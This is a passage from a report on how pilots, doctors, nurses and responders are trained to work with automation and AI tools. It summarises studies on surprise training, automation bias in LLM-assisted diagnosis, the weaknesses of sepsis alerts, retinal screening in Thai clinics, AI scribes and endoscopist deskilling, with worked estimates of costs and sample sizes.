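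All 20 then took off from a different airport. The right engine slowly lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed these two faults make the aircraft roll, so the pilot has to land fast or use little power. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway. Of the other ten, only two did, and four lost control in the air.

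The result is impressive because the two groups had spent equal time in the simulator. An airline could get this benefit by having its instructors change the scenarios, without taking pilots off duty for longer. But the test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until the next session six months later. Each group also had only ten pilots, though the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

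The pilots in this experiment also faced a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders, when their airspeed indicator began to read steadily lower than their true speed. The group with unpredictable practice took an average of 118 seconds to name the fault and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Although the researchers included this test mainly to check that the groups were equally able to begin with, its result gives no reason to think that half an hour of varied practice makes a pilot better at surprises in general. The pilots with unpredictable practice seem to have gained a better understanding of how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, which they could apply in a new situation.

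The Flight Safety Foundation describes a larger experiment on startle, the involuntary jolt that follows a sudden shock, with 40 two-pilot crews from a major US airline. Half the crews first had a briefing and simulator practice on handling startling events. Twenty crews then flew a low-altitude scenario and 20 flew a high-altitude one. In the high-altitude scenario, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot dropped out and a stall warning came on briefly. Examiners scored each crew from 1 (lost the aircraft) to 5, and a 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline pilot. The trained crews scored significantly higher. However, each combination of scenario and training had only about ten crews, and the high-altitude scenario resembled the Air France 447 accident, which most airline pilots had heard about.

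Newer simulator work helps explain why the first seconds go badly. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) measured how fast pilots responded to sounds while they dealt with in-flight events. The more startled a pilot was, the slower the response. This is another reason to doubt that the four seconds Boeing allowed 737 MAX crews were enough, and it suggests that manufacturers should design for crews whose thinking is briefly slowed. The researchers did not test whether practice shortens the delay.

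There is not yet a single estimate of how well training for surprise works. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) found that the research did not allow a formal meta-analysis, which would pool the results of many studies. They also expect checklists to fall further behind because the number of possible states in a modern aircraft keeps growing. Airlines can train pilots for the problems they can foresee, and varied practice makes that training more effective, but the makers of new automation will keep introducing problems that nobody has practised.

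### Getting more out of a good diagnostic tool

Large language models such as ChatGPT have made training for clinicians more pressing, because a doctor can ask them anything and has to judge the answer. The first large trials were disappointing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors clinical vignettes and let half of them use GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, alongside their usual references. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

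One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the model because they had not been properly trained. Two trials in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), then studied doctors who had taken a course. According to LUMS, the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's public registration, had specified at least 10 hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing effective prompts and evaluating the answers.

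Twenty hours is a lot of training, 40 times the length of Waymo's online course for emergency crews. Training 500 doctors at a hospital would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million at an assumed $100 an hour, not counting the patients those doctors would otherwise have seen.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on the trial that tested whether the model helped. Sixty licensed doctors took the course, and 58 completed the trial. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Graders who did not know each doctor's group marked both reasoning and diagnosis. Doctors with the model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for doctors with only conventional resources. After adjustment, the gap was 27.5 points, with the true figure probably between about 23 and 32. The two groups took about the same time per case.

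The trials can't show whether the course explains why the model raised doctors' scores by 27.5 points in Pakistan but only two points in the United States. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial took the course, including those who then worked without the model, so the trial measured what the model adds for trained doctors. Measuring what the course adds would have required a group of untrained doctors in the same trial. The two countries' doctors also had very different scores without the model. The Americans scored 74%, which left them little room to improve. With the model, the trained Pakistani doctors still scored slightly below the untrained Americans, although the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

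The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who were using it, so even after 20 hours of training they must have disregarded a good deal of sound advice. But according to LUMS, doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. Always following the model would have raised the doctors' average score but worsened their results in those cases.

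### Noticing bad advice

The clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine predates the chatbot era. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. As Sánchez recounts, the radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

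| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Years of reading mammograms also train people far more deeply than any course on AI could. However, a tool that starts out perfect and is then wrong 30% of the time is unusually misleading, and radiologists in a clinic would probably learn to distrust it.

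Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI tool could protect its users by showing its reasons, as designers had hoped. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from vignettes. They were right 73% of the time without AI, and an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between these two results could have been due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way.

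These figures allow a rough calculation of what a course in catching errors might be worth. Suppose a share b of a tool's advice comes from a model as bad as the biased one and the rest from the ordinary one. The tool stops being useful when the gains and losses cancel out:

2.9 × (1 − b) = 11.3 × b, so b = 2.9 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 20%.

If a course halved the harm from biased advice to 5.65 points and left the gains unchanged, the break-even share would rise to 2.9 ÷ 8.55, or about 34%. A hospital could then tolerate a noticeably worse tool. But the benefit could vanish if the course also made clinicians suspicious of good advice, so a trial has to measure how training changes their responses to both good and biased advice.

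Since then, the most direct test of trained doctors has been Qazi's other trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 Pakistani doctors diagnosed six vignettes each. They had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. All of them could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

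Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The damage per flawed case was probably larger. If the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, the whole gap comes from the other half:

14 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points per flawed case.

Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those doctors, their loss was about 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points. That is in the range of the loss among very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion, but the tasks are too different to say whether the course helped.

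The trial had no untrained group either, so half of the comparison that would answer the question is missing.

| | Sound advice | Errors in half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the 20-hour course | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Doctors without it | Nobody measured this | Nobody measured this |

Comparing the rows in the left column would show whether the course helps doctors use a good tool, and comparing them in the right column would show whether it helps them resist a bad one. Without those comparisons, we don't know whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points, 30, or no more than the trained ones. The trial does show that a large risk remained after a long course that explicitly taught critical evaluation. That should worry a hospital that relies on training as its main safeguard.

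*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot study in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. Practice on cases makes this training closer to the Dutch pilots' than a lecture alone would be, but all the students heard the lecture, so the study cannot measure the lecture's effect.

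### How often the tool is wrong

The harm also depends on how often a tool makes mistakes, and the experiments with planted errors make them unusually common. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of an AI model for diagnosing lung tissue, instead counted errors that arose naturally. Pathologists read samples with and without the model, in random order. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the model.

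The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. The researchers attributed 12 pathologist errors strictly to adopting the model's mistake. That is one for every ten wrong predictions, compared with a loss of about 60 points among the inexperienced mammogram readers. The real susceptibility was probably somewhat higher than one in ten, because pathologists would have got some of those difficult samples wrong anyway, leaving fewer correct readings for the model to overturn.

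Per 1,000 readings, the two figures give

1,000 × 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 2 errors, and 1,000 × 0.023 × 0.60 ≈ 14 errors.

Either number could be well worth accepting for the large gain in accuracy. It also means that a maker who halves the model's error rate halves these mistakes for every pathologist, whether or not they have taken a course. Patients with rare conditions may do worse than average, though, if the model's mistakes are concentrated among them.

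General-purpose language models make more mistakes than a specialised tool of this kind. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that accuracy rose among 46 doctors at every level of training and experience, but they also followed the model when it was wrong. The same doctor can show both effects, and an average score does not reveal the second.

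Doctors in clinics may copy AI less than doctors in experiments do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared information before real patients saw a specialist. The researchers then tested whether software could tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the researchers planted no errors, and such software would not detect a doctor who wrongly accepted one diagnosis in 50.

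### Changing the tool instead of the doctor

Redesigning the AI tool, as well as training doctors, can help the two work better together. After the disappointing result of Goh's trial, Everett and colleagues tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* by giving GPT-4 written instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then described where they agreed and disagreed and added comments. Among the 70 clinicians who took part, those who saw the model's opinion before giving their own averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those with conventional resources averaged 75%. The model alone scored 90%.

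So a better workflow also raised scores. An outline of disagreements might also help a doctor catch mistakes, since it points out cases where either the doctor or the model must be wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show that it does. If the outline does help, doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the model's would seem better protected, and in this trial answering first lowered scores by at most a few points.

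AI explanations look more promising than they did in 2023. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They worked alone or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2% over working alone and by 7.2% over the single diagnosis. GPT-4 made frequent errors on these cases, so some of the benefit probably came from radiologists spotting faulty steps.

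The only explanation clinicians in Jabbour's study got was a highlighted patch of an X-ray, which does not show why the model reached its conclusion. A written argument gives a radiologist reasoning to check, but it can also persuade. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis on the screen, although the explanations contained errors. A designer would need to test each format on cases where the model is wrong and count how many errors the doctors catch.

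The time available also matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. The researchers saw signs of overreliance there too. A doctor in that position has less chance to form an opinion before the AI makes suggestions than one reading a vignette at a desk, and an emergency physician has even less.

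None of these trials compared a course with a redesigned tool, so they give no direct evidence of which prevents more harm per hour or per dollar. The Georgia Tech simulator work on collision avoidance in aviation came closer, with both automatic responses and a training programme improving compliance. A suitable trial for doctors would need four groups, given a course, a redesigned tool, both or neither. Each group would see a mix of sound and flawed advice, with the flawed share closer to 2% than to 50%. Because each doctor would see so few errors, the trial would need hundreds of doctors, which may be why nobody has done it.

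Employers may have a cheaper option than either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the degree of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It suggests helping users accurately judge how well a system performs. A hospital could do that by printing the tool's local error rate next to each recommendation, which would take doctors almost no time to learn.

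### Police and fire crews

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment in which police or fire crews deal with a driverless car. Trefz and colleagues recommended such a trial, with real responders and working vehicles. Until somebody runs one, the case for responder courses rests on studies of people in other jobs.

The studies of surprise matter most for responders, who have no tool to get more out of and seldom rely on one that could mislead them. A course that walks officers through one stalled car in a sunny car park would resemble the scripted half of the Dutch experiment. To copy the half that worked, trainers would vary the problem without telling officers in advance what it was. The doors might be locked in one run, the hotline busy in another and a passenger unconscious in a third.

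The test should come without warning too, and the number of crews it needs depends on how much clearing times vary. A standard formula for comparing two groups, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where n is the number of crews in each group, s the standard deviation of the clearing times and d the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose that clearing times vary with a standard deviation of four minutes and that a saving of two minutes would be worth having. Then

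n = 2 × 7.84 × 16 ÷ 4 ≈ 63 crews.

Two groups would need 126 crews, more than three times as many as in the startle experiment. A third group, with a car that any officer could release by hand, would bring the total to 189 and show whether a change by the maker saves more time than a course does.

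## Observation of AI tools in hospitals and clinics

Most experiments last an afternoon, so they miss how people change a tool, and their own work, over months of using it. Researchers who spend time in a hospital or go through its records can see those changes and the extra work they involve. They have a harder time showing that a tool caused a change in patients' care, because the patients, staff and workload often change in the same months.

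### Fitting a monitor to the operating room

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, followed doctors through 22 heart and chest operations as a new computerised monitor came into use. The monitor, which was not AI, had one screen of windows and menus in place of a set of separate devices, each with its own display. Anaesthetists could arrange the readings as they liked, but a new window could cover an old one, and a reading they used to see at a glance might now be several menu steps away. The extra work tended to come at the busiest moments of an operation, a pattern that researchers call clumsy automation.

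The anaesthetists first adjusted the monitor, setting its windows in a fixed layout so that each reading was always in the same place, as it had been on the old devices. Cook and Woods call this system tailoring, which means changing a device or its settings so that people can keep working as before. The anaesthetists also changed their own routines, for example by using the menus in quiet periods so that they would not need them in a crisis. This is task tailoring, in which people change how they work to suit the device.

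Both kinds of tailoring hid the monitor's faults from its designers, much as pilots' workarounds did in the cockpit. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) attribute this to practitioners' sense of responsibility for the patient. The flexible display had been a selling point, but the doctors gave up most of its flexibility to make the monitor usable.

Some of this tailoring is ordinary learning. Most people ignore most of a word processor's functions without any harm. Tailoring becomes a safety problem when it works on ordinary days but fails on unusual ones, or when it only partly protects the patient.

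Woods and colleagues describe problems with a drug pump used in heart surgery. Doctors might set up six of the pumps for one operation, to control blood pressure and heart rate. The pump could show several different alarm messages for the same fault, and most alarms came as the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine, when the doctors were busiest. In a series of incidents, a pump delivered a drug when the doctors believed it was off. They treated the sudden changes in the patient's condition without realising that the pump was the cause, and nobody came to harm. The doctors already knew the pump was easy to set up wrongly, but the precautions they had invented were largely ineffective.

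A hospital's own paperwork may not reveal such faults. Three researchers, including Cook and Woods, examined every incident in one medical service over six months. When a clumsy computer system had contributed to an incident, the official review rarely considered its role. Reviewers focused on the individuals involved and on how they should work around the system in future. A designer who read only those reviews would have concluded that users needed to be more careful or better trained.

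### What a sepsis alert costs the staff

Sepsis alerts show the same problem on a much larger scale. The evaluation that exposed the weakness of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model came from the University of Michigan in 2021. Researchers there compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays over about ten and a half months. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model caught 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, or 18%. Staff who responded to every flag would have had to examine

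6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8 patients

for each case of sepsis. That understates the work, because doctors had already started treating most of the 843 in time. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to examine

6,971 ÷ 183 ≈ 38 patients

for each one they might otherwise have treated too late.

Epic's own tests had produced much better figures. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, with Epic relying on billing codes. The Michigan team considered these codes too imprecise about the onset of sepsis to be useful to a hospital. A hospital that planned its staffing around Epic's figures would have been unprepared for 22 flagged patients a day.

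Later checks suggest another reason why the model looked better on paper. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model did little better than a coin toss on scores calculated before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of its apparent accuracy came after doctors had begun to suspect an infection, when the software could use their orders and treatments in the record. An alert that arrives after a doctor already suspects an infection adds work and has very little benefit.

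Accuracy also varied from place to place. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model across nine hospitals in one network and found that it did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common. It changed over time too. When Covid-19 reached the United States, daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% within weeks, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients after cancelling routine surgery. The share of patients who set off an alert therefore more than doubled:

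1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2 times.

The software had not changed, and the patients were sicker. A one-off trial could not have detected this kind of drift, but a hospital that counted its alerts each week would have noticed it at once.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that defined the onset of sepsis differently, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses the variation between hospitals, but it gives them a job that the vendor used to do. A hospital that trains its own copy also has to test it, since a study of another hospital's copy may no longer apply. A large university hospital has statisticians who can do this, while a small rural one may have to pay outside experts or skip the test.

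### Nurses as go-betweens at Duke

Duke University Health System developed its own deep-learning tool, Sepsis Watch, which went live in its emergency department in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Because Duke both built and used the tool, it had reason to consider the software and the staffing together. It assigned the alerts to its rapid response nurses, experienced staff who normally go to patients whose condition is getting worse, so that busy emergency doctors did not have to deal with them alone. The nurses watched the app and phoned the doctor in charge when a patient looked at risk.

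The calls were awkward because a nurse from another team was telling a doctor about a patient the nurse had often not seen, based on a score that neither of them could explain. In WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients*, Duke nurse practitioner Dina Sarro recalled doctors asking why the software had raised a warning. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said. Some doctors were indifferent and others suspicious. Data & Society, which published the main study of the project, describes in *Disruption and Repair* how the nurses used their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules and worked out new routines that made the warnings easier to accept.

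Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this repair work. A new tool disrupts who tells whom what and who has the standing to question whom, and someone has to repair those relations before the tool can help. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, and Elish and Watkins found that such work is often hidden and undervalued. Elish had earlier described how a worker can absorb the blame for a machine's failure, but at Duke workers were largely responsible for the tool's success, and the credit could easily have gone to the software.

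Duke did at least pay for the role. Keeping one nurse on duty day and night only to watch for sepsis alerts would take 8,760 hours a year, or about $526,000 at an assumed cost of $60 an hour. Most hospitals would instead add the job to an existing role, as Duke did. At Michigan's rate of 22 flagged patients a day, spending ten minutes on each would take almost four hours. If a hospital buys an alert and creates no role for it, that time comes out of what bedside nurses and doctors have for other patients.

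The need for repair also continues after the launch. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, write that digital services tend to stay in "permanent beta", released unfinished and then developed through repeated failures and fixes. Each update to a sepsis model could mean explaining it to doctors again.

The evidence from Duke is detailed, but it comes from one hospital and a small amount of fieldwork. Elish's first account drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. She also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), in which the tool's developers described their work. Her closeness to the developers probably helped her see how the nurses worked, but it could also have made her kinder to the project. Interviews cannot establish whether fewer patients died of sepsis. Researchers would need to compare similar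 patients with and without the tool to find that out.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

In Thailand, patients also had to adapt. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. Nurses took the photographs, made a first assessment and sent the images to an eye specialist, whose reply could take weeks. Google had developed software that could assess an image within minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the software.

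The nurses had good reason to want help, as their skill at reading the images varied. Beede and colleagues found that most felt able to say whether the disease was present but were less sure how to judge its severity.

The software did not grade photographs that were too dark or blurred, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly for the camera, and nurses were annoyed when the system rejected images they could read themselves. Retaking photographs kept other patients waiting, and a slow internet connection could hold up the whole queue. Under the original rules, a patient whose image could not be graded by the software had to see a specialist, often at another hospital. Some patients lost a day's work to find out that nothing was wrong, and for this reason some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in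 the study.

Rejecting doubtful images was sensible, since a wrong all-clear could lead to someone losing their sight. However, the developers had chosen the threshold for rejection, and nurses and patients had to deal with the consequences. After seeing this, the researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist would review rejected images alongside the patient's record before anyone had to travel. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* uses the fieldwork to argue for studying clinics before launch. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which makes their willingness to publish an unflattering result more impressive.

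*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai study, which included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists re-read every image as a safety measure, so during the study the software gave patients faster answers but did not reduce the specialists' reading. Clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including people with poor sight or images the software could not grade. The accuracy figure does not measure how many photographs a nurse had to take to get a usable one, which researchers learned about by observing work in the clinic.

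### Checking notes that software has written

AI scribes, a newer tool, create work that is even harder to observe. They record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which the doctor has to check, correct and sign. Many doctors like these tools because they let them look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

The measured savings of time are modest. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with usual practice, and the other made no clear difference. If a note takes five minutes and a doctor sees 20 patients a day, 9.5% comes to

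5 × 20 × 0.095 = 9.5 minutes a day.

The Permanente Medical Group, a large practice in California, estimated in 2025 that AI scribes had saved its doctors almost 16,000 hours over about 2.5 million visits, or about 23 seconds a visit.

These figures are net of the time doctors spend checking the drafts. Hospital software logs how long a note is open, but not whether the doctor is typing, reading closely or thinking about something else. A doctor who signs the draft after a quick glance shows up in the logs as saving a lot of time. Time saved is therefore a poor measure of a scribe unless somebody also counts the errors that get through, and the Los Angeles doctors did report occasional mistakes that mattered clinically.

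Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because a doctor can see a wrong drug name in the note but has to remember the conversation to notice that the scribe left out a symptom. That is hard for a doctor who checks 20 notes at the end of the day. Bainbridge's point about monitoring also applies, because checking gets more tedious as the scribe becomes more reliable. Researchers could measure the problem by comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits, and by watching how doctors check them.

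### Did AI make Polish endoscopists worse?

Colonoscopy has produced the best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which detection was 20% higher with AI, mostly because doctors found more very small growths.

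Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who use AI perform when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors had AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

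| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with the true fall probably between 1.6 and 10.5. On these figures, AI lowered detection across the centres as a whole. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it arrived and in 24% afterwards, counting patients examined with and without the software.

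Budzyń and colleagues also concluded that the randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the unaided doctors in them were often using AI on other days, which could have made them less attentive. In Poland, performance with AI looks about 3 points better than unaided performance after AI was introduced, but about 3 points worse than unaided performance before.

There are several other possible explanations for the fall:

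- The patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and the fall remained, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.
- The doctors were busier. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could explain the result. Hurried endoscopists tend to miss more, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so they could not check.
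- Chance played a part. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12 points. An unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three, whatever happens in between.

The fall was also uneven, which is odd if it came from a general human tendency to lean on machines. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop was small enough to be chance. Most of the doctors did find fewer adenomas, but many had done too few procedures for a reliable comparison.

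The detection rate with AI on also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. If only the doctors' unaided skill had faded, the software should have made up for most of the loss, yet the doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the software didn't compensate, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The fall with AI on was not statistically clear, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

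Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. But they could easily become less watchful on days without AI, and the researchers suggested that doctors may grow less motivated and less focused. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy barely changed.

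### Replies and a Norwegian test

Other doctors responded in letters to the journal. Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees might learn to look for the software's markings instead of polyps, and wanted regular sessions with the AI off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, preferred the term "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the tool is off or wrong. They recommended measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

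*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

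| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final results were about the same as at the start. The software made little difference to the experienced doctors at any stage.

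This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish results less than it seems to. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after AI had been removed entirely, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. That fits a lapse of attention better than a lost skill, and it would do little to reassure a hospital that plans to keep its AI but sometimes has to work without it.

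The Norwegian study could also have missed a moderate loss. Its estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of as much as 24% in their odds of finding a polyp. That would take their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a fall of 5 points and close to the Polish figure. The Norwegian count, unlike the Polish one, also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI helps most to detect and which doctors who depend on it might be most likely to miss without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but they caution that doctors' skills can change over such a long period for unrelated reasons.

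Changes over time are an even bigger problem for studies that compare different periods. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a study that used a large network of patient records to compare colonoscopies in 2015–2019 with those in 2022–2025, when AI was spreading. The researchers matched patients in the two periods on recorded characteristics. But matching does not account for other changes between the periods, such as better cameras or stricter quality targets, and colonoscopies in the later period did not necessarily use AI.

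Comparing doctors with and without AI in the same period avoids that problem, though the doctors or patients may still differ in ways nobody recorded. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, from January 2026, covers 17,604 routine colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.3% without. That gain of about 2 points is much smaller than the randomised trials might suggest, and there was no gain for advanced adenomas.

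### What practice without AI would cost

Regular AI-off sessions sound like a cheap precaution, but patients would pay for them. Take a hypothetical hospital that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the software off for one in five. If AI adds 2.9 points to detection, as it seemed to in Poland after its introduction, those sessions would miss adenomas in

200 × 0.029 ≈ 6 patients a year.

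If the hospital skipped the sessions, its doctors might be 6 points worse whenever the software failed. Suppose it was out of action for two weeks a year, or about 40 colonoscopies. The loss would be

40 × 0.06 ≈ 2 patients a year.

On these figures, scheduling AI-off sessions does more harm than good. The sessions would do more good than harm if doctors who depend on AI also perform worse while using it. In Poland, doctors' adenoma detection rate with AI was 3.1 percentage points lower than before AI was introduced, equivalent to 31 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 colonoscopies. A hospital deciding whether to schedule these sessions therefore most needs to know whether dependence on AI worsens doctors' performance even on days when they have it. The Polish study cannot settle this because its patients and workload also changed.

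A crossover trial could test this, as Budzyń and colleagues proposed. Researchers would randomly assign endoscopists to several months with or without AI, then swap the groups. Both groups would also have test days with the software off. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would require about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each group, and more after allowing for differences between doctors. The Polish researchers had fewer than that in either period, but four centres of the same size could collect enough within a year.

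## Surveys of how prepared workers are

Observational studies and experiments usually cover only a few workplaces. Researchers can use surveys to ask thousands of workers whether they have had training, who gave it and what they still need. However, workers choose whether to answer, so the results may not represent the whole workforce, and a small change in a question or definition can move a result by ten percentage points.

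### Doctors

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' association, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It did not report a response rate, and it counted some people who answered only part of the questionnaire.

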